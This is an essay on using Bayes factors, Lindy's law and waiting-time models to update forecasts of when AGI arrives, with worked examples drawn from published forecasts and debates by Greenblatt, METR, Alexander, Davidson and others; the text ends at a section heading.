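"AGI is not close, because today's models still can't do X" is an argument from ignorance, which infers that something is false from a lack of evidence for it. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in the 2000s that such arguments, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy, range from worthless to strong, and that Bayes' rule explains the difference. "This drug has no side effects, because fifty trials found none" is a good argument, since fifty trials would probably have found side effects if there were any. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad one, since nobody could have proved it even if there were no ghosts. In their experiments, people found an argument based on fifty trials more convincing than one based on a single trial, as the analysis predicts.

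With a limitation claim, the forecaster has to ask whether models would probably have passed the test by now if AGI were near. Suppose she thinks they had a 95% chance of failing if AGI is not coming by 2035 and a 60% chance if it is. The failure then favours a late date by a factor of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and lowers her forecast for AGI by 2035 from 30% to 21%. If the models had passed, the same estimates would have favoured an early date by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8, and raised her forecast to 77%.

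The failure changes her forecast so little because she expected it under both hypotheses. Before the test, she would have put its probability at 84.5%. Her two possible forecasts after the test, weighted by the probability of each result, average exactly 30%, which was her forecast before the test. This average equals the earlier forecast for any test. If she expects a test to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now.

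The same failure in 2034 would be far stronger evidence against AGI by the end of 2035. If AGI were coming by then, models would have perhaps a 10% chance of still failing, and a 30% forecast would drop to about 4%.

The 60% is the hardest number to choose in this example, because it depends on whether the ability is necessary and how late it might arrive. Some evidence from 2026 supports a higher number. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 many people in the AI industry believed AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance in design. Within two months, programmers were handing over whole projects to AI agents, though as far as Wiblin could tell nobody had made any progress on the supposed blockers in that time. If abilities that experts call essential often turn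 out not to be, models could keep failing such tests until shortly before AGI, and the factor should be closer to 1.

Wiblin also separates what impressed him from what surprised him. He had expected the length of tasks that AI agents can complete to keep doubling every four months. It did, so although the result impressed him, he did not change his forecast. He counted five developments as reasons to expect AGI sooner and one, agents' continuing trouble with messy real-world work, as a reason to expect it later. Overall, he brought his timeline forward by about a year, but he did not give a Bayes factor for any of them.

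### The fact that an expert says so

Readers often update on an expert's eminence before they consider the expert's reasons. They then need to estimate how likely the expert would be to make the claim if AGI were near and if it were far away. LeCun has argued against large language models for years and would probably be doing so in 2026 in either case. If the probability is 90% when AGI is near and 95% when it is far away, his statement has a Bayes factor of 0.95, which lowers a 30% forecast that AGI is near to 29%. Better estimates would have to come from the record of past expert claims.

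A change of mind is usually more informative. Andrej Karpathy, whom Wiblin quotes, called AI agents slop in October 2025 and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. But he was reacting to agents that anyone could try, so a reader who has already accounted for their performance should update only a little on his reaction.

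AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that some researchers at AI companies expect an Automated Coder by 2029, meaning that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence for it. Suppose the probability that at least one respected insider predicts an Automated Coder by 2029 is 99% if it is coming by then and 90% if it is not. The prediction then has a Bayes factor of 1.1, while the absence of any such prediction would have had a Bayes factor of 1/10. The project gives such predictions little weight, because many other researchers have longer timelines.

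Sometimes only the expert has seen the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider can only estimate how likely METR would be to reach its conclusions if they were true and if they were false, because she can't estimate how probable the hidden evidence would be under each hypothesis.

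### Reasoning without new observations

An essay can persuade readers without reporting any new facts. Suppose its readers already know that a model's weights stay fixed after release and that further training makes models forget, and the essay shows from these facts alone that larger models will not learn lastingly from experience. The usual form of Bayes' rule can't account for any change in the readers' beliefs, because a fact they already knew has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so its Bayes factor is 1. The standard theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that people already know every logical consequence of what they believe, so an argument alone could not teach them anything.

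The philosopher Clark Glymour made the first of these difficulties famous in 1980 as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts by slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory. But since they already knew about the shift, conditioning on it could not raise the theory's probability.

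Colin Howson, another philosopher, proposed asking how probable the evidence would have been if one had not known it. A forecaster could imagine that she had never heard of catastrophic forgetting and ask how surprised she would be to learn of it if AGI were near. This often helps, but the imagined state is ill-defined, because without that knowledge she would also have different views on much else, including AGI.

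Ian Hacking had challenged logical omniscience itself in 1967. He argued that a person can reasonably be uncertain about a logical truth until she has worked it out, and can give it a probability in the meantime. In 1983 Daniel Garber applied this idea to old evidence by treating "the theory implies the fact" as a separate claim with its own probability. Einstein knew about Mercury's orbit all along. What he learned in 1915 was that his theory implied it. That discovery supports the theory if it was more probable given that the theory is true than given that it is false:

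P(theory implies fact | theory true, fact) > P(theory implies fact | theory false, fact)

Critics replied that physicists take Mercury's orbit itself as support for the theory, not the discovery that the theory implies it. A student who learns the theory and this implication on the same day never makes Garber's update, but she also has good reason to count the orbit as evidence for the theory.

Garber's approach is still the most practical one for a reader of essays. The reader's new evidence is that someone has used facts she already knew to make an argument she finds convincing after checking it. Suppose she thinks a capable critic would have produced such an argument with 80% probability if AGI is not coming by 2035, and with 50% probability if it is, because convincing arguments against methods that later succeed are not rare. The Bayes factor is then 5/8, and her forecast of AGI by 2035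 falls from 30% to 21%. If she were so good at spotting flaws that the 50% dropped to 10%, the factor would be 1/8 and her forecast would fall to 5%. The size of the update therefore depends on how well she tells good arguments from bad ones, which is easy to confuse with how convinced she feels.

Good called his account of learning by thought dynamic or evolving probability. For example, a chess player's probability that her position is winning changes as she analyses it, although the rules already determine the answer. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this idea rigorous by describing a market in which traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays a dollar if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader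 with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this standard. The prices come to obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list a sequence of provable statements, the algorithm learns to give them high probabilities long before their proofs appear. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. But the algorithm is far too slow for real problems, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. The result shows that forecasts can change through reasoning alone without becoming arbitrary, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the Bayes factor for a particular essay.

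In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, Greenblatt mentions that his timelines had lengthened moderately in the previous week just because he had thought about them more. He still gives precise percentages because he suspects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse.

### Updating a whole timeline

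Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability of AGI by 2030, 35% for 2031–2040, and 35% for later or never. She then reads a well-supported claim about a limitation of AI and judges how probable that claim would be in each case.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.120 | 18% |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.245 | 36% |
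| Later or never | 35% | 0.9 | 0.315 | 46% |

The products add up to 0.68, and she divides each by that total to get the last column. The total is also the probability she would have assigned to the evidence in advance. A period gains probability if the evidence was more than 0.68 probable assuming AI arrives in that period, and loses probability if it was less. The middle period hardly changes because its figure was close to 0.68. If she spreads the middle period's probability evenly over the decade, her median moves from late 2036 to the end of 2039.

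Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so she would get the same answer from 4, 7 and 9. She doesn't have to judge how probable the essay was in absolute terms, only how the cases compare, for example that the essay was a little less than half as probable in the first case as in the last.

A single Bayes factor for "AGI by 2030" can also mislead, because two people who agree on every likelihood in the table can get different factors. The likelihoods for the other two periods average 0.8, which gives a factor of exactly 1/2. With the same likelihoods, someone who put 10% on 2031–2040 and 60% on later would get 0.46, and someone with those two priors reversed would get 0.55. The factors differ because a hypothesis such as "no AGI by 2030" combines several possibilities, and the probability of the evidence under it depends on how a person weights them.

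### Working backwards from published forecasts

Forecasters rarely publish Bayes factors, but some publish a probability before and after an update. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the factor they implicitly used. Greenblatt has published two such updates on whether AI research and development will be fully automated by the start of 2029.

| Deadline | When he updated | Before | After | Implied Bayes factor |
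|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | August 2025 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
| Start of 2033 | August 2025 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Start of 2029 | Early 2026 | 15% | "a bit below 30%" | about 2.3 |

Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the first update came after OpenAI released GPT-5. He had thought it quite possible that 2025 would bring very fast progress, with agents completing eight-hour software tasks by that August. Instead, the length of task they could complete was doubling about every 135 days. This was faster than the historical 210 days, but there had been no big jump.

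His two deadlines give probabilities for three periods. His probability that automation arrives before 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, a ratio of 0.6. For 2029 to 2032 it rose from 25% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2, and for later years it rose from 50% to 55%, a ratio of 1.1. So he treated the evidence as twice as probable if automation arrives between 2029 and 2032 as it would be if automation arrived before 2029. This fits his explanation that steady progress makes it safer to extrapolate the trend into the early 2030s but makes a very early date less likely.

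Greenblatt got his 15% by first estimating a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 agents would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, then judging that going from there to full automation would probably take well over a year. The Bayes factor of 0.53 summarises that reasoning after the fact. He did not use it to reach the 15%, and he may never have asked himself how probable GPT-5's results would be if automation were close.

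In early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability. When one model beat his expectations, he had not changed his estimate much, because some variation between models is normal. But the next releases beat his expectations too. AI systems were also completing large, easily checked software projects that would take people months. He had expected them to complete tasks of this kind about 4 times as long as those in METR's test suite, but the ratio was about 20.

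Taking "a bit below 30%" as 29% gives a factor of 2.3, but according to a footnote, the 30% is for a weaker milestone, the point at which an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, the milestone he used earlier, he gives perhaps 26%, which makes the factor 2.0. Multiplying 0.53 by 2.0 gives about 1.05, so the two updates almost cancelled out and left him close to where he had started in January 2025.

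A shift in a median is not enough to calculate a Bayes factor. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's new median gives a 50% chance by mid-2028. If he had previously put that chance at 35%, the factor was 1.9, and if at 20%, it was 4. We would need his full earlier distribution to know the actual factor. The shift also reflected new data and changes to the forecasting model. For example, Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks three years long, but he reduced this to one year because a new AI model had impressed him.

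### One report, several updates

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to some of the largest public updates of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

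They then applied Bayes' rule by simulation. Their forecasting model generates many possible futures, and they kept only those that matched the estimated speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for AI that would replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because the futures that met both conditions showed slower growth.

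This method updates the whole distribution at once and avoids judging likelihoods by intuition. But if the filter keeps only futures very close to 1.7, it treats METR's rough estimate as exact. A better filter would weight each future by how probable METR's report would be in it. The 4% also raises the possibility that the model was wrong, which filtering can't detect because it keeps only futures that the model can produce. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model, but said their analysis was too preliminary for strong conclusions. Calculating a Bayes factor would require comparing the 4% with the probability that a rival model gave the speed-up. The evidence would favour a rival by a factor of at least 10 if that rival had given the speed-up a 40% chance, but it would favour no rival if they had all given it 4%.

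In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) concentrates on such rival explanations, arguing that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If more computing power could explain most of the acceleration, the acceleration is less surprising in a world where automation is still some way off.

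He also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported that AI had made their work up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. An informal poll is fairly likely to produce high numbers whether or not the true effect is large.

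Tadepalli's other objection concerns the hypothesis. METR's findings bear on how soon AI can automate AI research, but they provide little evidence about whether automated research would quickly produce AI that beats top experts in every field, which many people with long timelines dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He makes only a minor update on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back.

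A report's Bayes factor also depends on what the reader already expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already saying about their pace. If the report was predictable, its factor was close to 1 for someone who had been paying attention, and many of the people who made large updates were catching up on evidence they had neglected. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely.

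### Double counting and selection

Multiplying Bayes factors for related evidence counts some of it more than once. Suppose models fail three tests of planning, each with the probabilities of 95% and 60% used above. Multiplying three factors of 0.63 takes a forecast of 30% down to 10%. But if the tests measure nearly the same ability, a model that fails the first will almost certainly fail the others whether AGI is near or far, so the forecast should stay close to the 21% implied by the first failure alone. A forecaster can avoid this error by taking the evidence in order and estimating how likely each item is under each hypothesis, given the earlier items. Two of Wiblin's five reasons for expecting AGI sooner were useful agents and rapid growth in AI companies' revenue. He should count the second only to the extent that revenue grew faster than he would expect given useful agents.

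Greenblatt points out a subtler case, in which he had already accounted for AI speeding up AI progress by helping with research. When he saw AI becoming more helpful, he could update toward AI being further along than he had thought, but he could not also treat all of the resulting acceleration as new.

Selective reporting can make a result almost worthless as evidence. Suppose models fail any given test with 30% probability if AGI is near and 60% if it is far. One failure on a test chosen in advance gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of a late date. But if a critic runs twenty independent tests and reports only one failure, the factor is about 1, because at least one failure was almost certain under either hypothesis. If the critic reported all twenty results, twelve failures would favour a late date by a factor of about 47, while nine would give a factor of about 1. A reader who can't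 find out how many tests a critic ran should keep the factor near 1, and the same caution applies when a company publishes its model's best demonstrations.

### Extreme factors and the Rootclaim debate

A very large Bayes factor requires the forecaster to be almost certain that she has understood the evidence. Suppose she thinks a model is nearly certain to fail a test if AGI is far away and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing if AGI is near. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance she has misunderstood the test, and that in this case the model is equally likely to pass or fail whether AGI is near or far. Her factor from a failure then drops from 10,000 to about 39. Hardly anyone understands what a limitation implies about the date of AGI reliably enough to justify even a factor of 39.

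A debate about the origin of COVID-19 shows that careful people can reach very different conclusions. Rootclaim, a company that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusion that the virus came from a laboratory. Its founder, Saar Wilf, debated Peter Miller, who argued for a natural origin through animals sold at a market in Wuhan. The debate lasted about fifteen hours, and both judges, who had scientific training, ruled for Miller in early 2024.

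The blogger Scott Alexander compared the Bayesian estimates of six people: the two debaters, the two judges, himself and one other observer. The estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without those of Miller, a debater whose numbers Alexander did not take entirely seriously, they still spanned about seven. Without either debater's estimates, the range was a factor of about 50, which is the difference in odds between a forecast of 50% and one of 98%.

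Everyone had access to largely the same facts, and much of the disagreement was over a few likelihoods. The most important was the chance that, if the virus had come from a laboratory, the first known large cluster of cases would appear at a market selling wild animals. Miller thought this would be an extraordinary coincidence. Wilf replied that a crowded market is a natural place for an outbreak to take off and be noticed, wherever the virus came from. He also argued that analysts seldom have grounds for such extreme Bayes factors, because they can't rule out explanations they have overlooked.

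Moderate disagreements also compound. If two people start from the same odds and their Bayes factors for ten pieces of evidence each differ threefold, always in the same direction, their final odds will differ by a factor of about 59,000. Agreeing on estimates about AGI may be no easier than it was in the COVID-19 debate, where the debaters had genetic sequences and case records to argue about. Making conditional forecasts before the evidence arrives at least prevents people from choosing likelihoods to fit the conclusion they want.

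### Words for strength

Many writers describe the strength of an argument in words, and several fields have official scales that match words to Bayes factors, but the scales differ. On the scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for science, "strong" means a factor between 10 and about 32. On a scale that British forensic scientists adopted in 2009, it means 1,000 to 10,000. If a reader's forecast for AGI by 2035 is 30%, strong evidence for it should raise the forecast to at least 81% on the first scale and above 99% on the second.

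Davidson doesn't put numbers on his "strong", "moderate" and "minor" updates, and he almost certainly isn't using either of these scales. Greenblatt's factors of 0.53 and 2.0 both fall in Jeffreys's lowest class, "not worth more than a bare mention", although the first cut his forecast by two-fifths and the second nearly doubled it. Such scales are designed for deciding whether an experiment has established something, so they are a poor guide to how far a forecast should move.

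Readers can even mistake the direction of weak evidence. Kristy Martire and colleagues gave mock jurors forensic evidence that slightly favoured guilt. When an expert described it in words, as weak or limited support for the prosecution, many jurors became less confident that the defendant was guilty. Someone who reads that an essay offers "weak evidence" for a later date could likewise move her forecast earlier.

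## From a missing idea to a waiting time

According to many essays about the limits of deep learning, AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, or a whole new "paradigm". Someone who accepts this has to ask how long researchers will take to find the idea and put it to use, because a missing idea delays AGI only for that long.

### A mixture of two timelines

A forecaster can keep two timelines, one for each possibility, and weight them:

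P(AGI by t) = s × F0(t) + (1 − s) × F1(t)

Here t is a number of years from now, and s is the probability that present methods, with more scale and ordinary improvements, will be enough to reach AGI. F0(t) is the probability of AGI within t years if they are enough, and F1(t) is the probability if AGI needs a new idea. The need and scaling premises of a limitation claim affect s, while the delay premise affects F1.

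Suppose she puts F0 at 50% and F1 at 36% for the next five years, and s at 0.6. Her forecast is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 36%, or 44%. If an essay convinces her that scaling will probably fall short, and she cuts s to 0.3, her forecast drops only to 40%. The essay has a Bayes factor of 2/7 on whether scaling is enough, which is a large update, but its factor on AGI within five years is only about 5/6.

The drop equals the change in s multiplied by the gap between F0 and F1, here 0.3 × 14 points. Two people can therefore disagree completely about whether language models will reach AGI and still have similar timelines, if both think a new idea would come quickly.

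### Lindy's law

The 36% comes from an argument that Scott Alexander made in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the main advances behind today's chatbots:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017
- training on human feedback in 2022
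- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

He then asks how far back the field would have to go to find the wrong turn. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without language models, so the missing idea would be about as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests an idea as big as deep learning itself.

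Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the next idea of that size should take about nine more years, and one as big as deep learning should take about sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the first arrives within three years, and a 25% chance that the second arrives within five.

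The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's argument about lifetimes leads to the same numbers. Suppose T0 years have passed since the last advance and T more will pass before the next. If the present is a random moment in that gap, the share already elapsed, T0/(T0 + T), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years exactly when that share is less than T0/(T0 + t), so:

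P(T > t) = T0/(T0 + t)

With T0 at nine years, this probability is 3/4 at three years and 1/2 at nine, which gives Alexander's 25th percentile and median. The chance that the idea arrives within five years is 5/14, or 36%. Long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, with a 25% chance of more than 27 years and a 10% chance of more than 81.

The law's usual wording leaves unclear whether the remaining time is a median or an average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, starts from the version in which the average remaining time is proportional to age. If the average remaining wait is nine years, the formula becomes (9/(9 + t))², the median falls to 3.7 years, and the chance of an arrival within five years rises to 59%. Alexander uses the median version. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't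 Save You*, he gives a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend will end within two years, which matches the median formula, 2/(7 + 2).

Treating the present as a random moment is also questionable. *How to Select Observers* (2020) points out that Gott's argument assumes the same number of observers at every moment, which is unreasonable in most cases. Far more people ask about AGI now than in 1980. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that if the number of people asking grows exponentially, a typical asker lives one doubling before the end. If interest in AI doubled every four years, the median wait would be four years, and AGI would have a 58% chance of arriving within five.

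Alexander recommends the law only for cases of true ignorance, and would rather extrapolate from current scaling. The law can't show that the wait will be short, but it is a reasonable check on someone who treats "AGI needs a new paradigm" as equivalent to "AGI is decades away", since that person needs a reason to expect a much longer wait than the last one.

### How many ideas are missing

Alexander's estimate assumes that one idea is missing. A model of how often ideas arrive shows how much the estimate depends on that number. If transformer-sized ideas arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the probability of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9), and the probability of at least two is 1 − e^(−t/9)(1 + t/9).

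| Ideas needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| Two | 11% | 30% | 65% |
| Three | 2% | 10% | 38% |

Going from one missing idea to two cuts the five-year chance by three-quarters. That is a much larger drop than in the earlier example, where going from "scaling is enough" to "one idea is missing" lowered the probability from 50% to 36%. So an essay that convincingly shows that models lack one ability still leaves out how many ideas are missing, which matters more.

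The table assumes that the ideas come one after another, as they must if the second builds on the first. If separate groups could look for both at once, with an average wait of nine years for each, the chance of having both within five years would be 18% instead of 11%.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of intelligence, gives the best-developed argument that many ideas are missing. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he suggests modelling the wait as a mixture of Erlang distributions, each describing the time until a given number of random events have happened. The forecaster weights them by how many ideas she thinks are missing, then stretches or compresses the result according to how many people are doing original research. Suppose she puts 30% on no ideas being missing, 30% on one, 20% on two and 20% on three. With F0 still at 50%, her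 five-year forecast is 30%. If she were sure that at most one idea was missing, it would be 45%.

Benson-Tilsen expects several missing ideas because he thinks evolution found the ingredients of a strong mind through a very rich search over a very long time, and people have so far found few of them. He also distrusts arguments of the form "we just need X", because researchers may publish something that counts as self-play, memory or continual learning without capturing most of what makes that ability powerful. For example, a program that plays a game against copies of itself is much simpler than the play through which children learn. If he is right, news that somebody has "solved" a missing ability should usually change a forecast less than the headline suggests.

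He calls his probabilities guesses and says the missing understanding could turn out to be a single insight. He puts his median at some time after 2035, which is a long timeline only compared with those of people who expect AGI this decade.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues with Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Another participant compared their dispute to whack-a-mole, because Demski can suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen names but should expect others that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. That makes eventual success more likely, but it doesn't show how many shortcomings remain, and each one takes time to fix.

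These estimates show when a lower s should change a forecast substantially. The next table repeats the cut in s from 0.6 to 0.3, with F0 at 50%, for four views of the missing idea.

| What is missing | F1 at 5 years | Forecast, s = 0.6 | Forecast, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea as big as the transformer | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| One idea as big as deep learning | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| One idea as big as the transformer, then three years' development | 18% | 37% | 28% |
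| Two ideas as big as the transformer, in sequence | 11% | 34% | 23% |

The cut also matters more to someone who expects scaling to work fast if it works at all. If F0 is 90%, even the first row's idea causes a 16-point fall. People with the shortest timelines should therefore change their forecasts most in response to a good argument against scaling.

### Learning the rate from failure

The constant-rate model assumes the rate is known, but *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats it as unknown and updates it after each year without success. The paper applies this method to AGI as a whole, but it works equally well for a single missing idea.

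Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n attempts that have all failed. Counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, as one attempt gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

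His own version has two adjustable inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance for the next attempt is:

1/(N + n/v)

Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After 64 years without AGI, the annual chance is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The 64 failures lowered the annual chance by less than a fifth, so the low forecast comes almost entirely from the initial judgement that AGI would be hard. Davidson bases that judgement on the record of ambitious technologies, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures, and he calls all these arguments fairly weak. First-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 seem reasonable to him.

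With one virtual success, multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives Lindy's formula with N − 1 years added to the time elapsed. Lindy's law is the special case N = 1, so Alexander's estimate leaves out any prior view of how hard such ideas are to find. Suppose that in 2017 a forecaster gave even odds that the next transformer-sized idea would come within nine years, which corresponds to N = 10. If she agrees with Alexander that none has come, her effective T0 is now 9 + 9 = 18 years. Her median wait is also 18 years, and her F1 at five years is 5/23, or 22%.

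Davidson also tries defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest system, which gives 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many attempts. His overall estimate for AGI by 2036 is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100, so Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the median after 2100, much later than the RAND review's description of his central estimate suggests.

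One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" that anybody could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson partly answers this by setting the first-trial probability from how likely success is over several decades, so it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But his estimate of that likelihood is still a guess.

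The larger problem is the evidence he leaves out on purpose, including how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low.

He also modelled AGI as requiring a set of independent breakthroughs. When he held fixed the chance of success in the first 100 years, the forecast for 2036 rose slightly as he added breakthroughs, from 4.2% with one to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The added requirements made AGI less likely in the early decades, which moved probability into the later ones. The forecast rises only because he stays neutral about how many breakthroughs have already happened. Accepting a limitation claim means assuming that a particular breakthrough is still missing, so the forecast can fall.

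### How fast ideas arrive

The rate depends heavily on which past advances count. Alexander's list has six in about seventy years, or one every twelve years, which gives a 35% chance of another within five years. Four of the six date from 2010 or later, or one every four years, which gives a 71% chance. But recent advances look bigger because they are recent. His list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, though the field was using backpropagation, which still trains neural networks, well before 2010. A list of every advance as large as the reasoning models of 2024 would be much longer, with shorter gaps between advances.

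Demski counts training on human feedback and training for reasoning as two major changes of direction in four years, and takes them as evidence that AI companies can change course when a method stalls. This evidence is relevant to a claimed limitation if the missing ability needs an advance of that size, but it is only weak evidence about an advance as big as deep learning.

Another objection is that people find the easy ideas first, so each new one should take longer. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers over time, which roughly cancels this effect, and that AI has grown faster than any field before it. He therefore treats the Lindy's law estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

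Benson-Tilsen thinks this counts the wrong people. Many new AI researchers work on scaling and varying existing ideas, and they tend to think alike, so the number doing original work on the nature of intelligence has grown much less. Adding people also does little to speed up insights that depend on one another. On this view, the rate of insights could stay flat or fall while the field grows tenfold.

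Alexander and Benson-Tilsen agree that companies have little reason to look for alternatives while scaling works, but would look for them if it stopped working. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies test existing proposals. Benson-Tilsen expects a slower shift, and gives this as his reason for thinking AGI is more likely in 2037 than in 2027. If hardly anyone has looked for a replacement since 2017, those nine years are weaker evidence that one is hard to find, and a poor guide to how soon one will come.

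### From the idea to AGI

F1 equals the chance of finding the idea only if AGI follows at once. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on the transformer, came five years after the design. Alexander argues that most of this time went on scaling up, which companies have now done, so they could give a new method enough computation almost immediately. His argument assumes that the new method runs well on the same chips. Sceptics prefer the example of backpropagation, which was first described about four decades before the image-recognition systems that made deep learning famous. In 2024 LeCun himself said that the research plan he had published two years earlier would take at least a decade and probably much more.

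Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects almost no delay. He thinks language models will never reach AGI, and that the missing idea is the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He expects this algorithm to be fairly simple, because the cortex has a fairly uniform structure and about 25,000 genes have to specify it along with the rest of the body. Once researchers have a version that can do anything impressive, he expects superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, to follow within about two years and perhaps at once. He thinks this last step might take no more than 30 person-years of research, and that a single gaming computer's processor might be enough to train a human-level system.

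Byrnes's critics reply that weaker versions would come first, and that companies would combine them with language models, so progress would look more continuous. The core of a language model is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet developers needed years to make it as capable as it is now. Byrnes answers that the brain does not learn by imitating text, so a copy of its algorithm may have to be nearly complete before it can do anything that language models can't.

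The missing idea could arrive suddenly and still be many years away. In 2025 Byrnes put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If "probably" means 80%, with 10% on each side, his F1 at five years is 10%, well below Alexander's 36%. For someone who shared that F1 and had F0 at 50%, cutting s from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the five-year forecast from 34% to 22%. Byrnes's own forecast would not change, because his s is already close to zero. He also thinks the trends that other forecasters extrapolate are little help in predicting when the idea will come, and that it might come without warning.

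AI could shorten the wait if it made researchers faster. In the constant-rate model, doubling the speed of research has the same effect as doubling the time available, so the chances of finding one, two and three ideas within five years rise to the ten-year figures of 67%, 30% and 10%. Whether AI can speed up the search for missing ideas depends on what is missing. Demski argues that language models could keep their basic limitations and still be good enough to accelerate the research that removes them. Byrnes expects them to remain helpful tools, like better programming software. Benson-Tilsen says he would expect AGI much sooner if a model were producing new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate. If the missing ability is producing new concepts, AI will speed up the experiments and proofs, but people may still have to supply the idea.

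## How past limitation claims turned out

Models of how long it will take to find a missing idea assume that the forecaster already believes one is missing. Forecasters often believe this because an expert said so. Experts have been claiming since the 1960s that computers will never do certain things, so a forecaster can check how those claims turned out before updating on a new one.

### What to count

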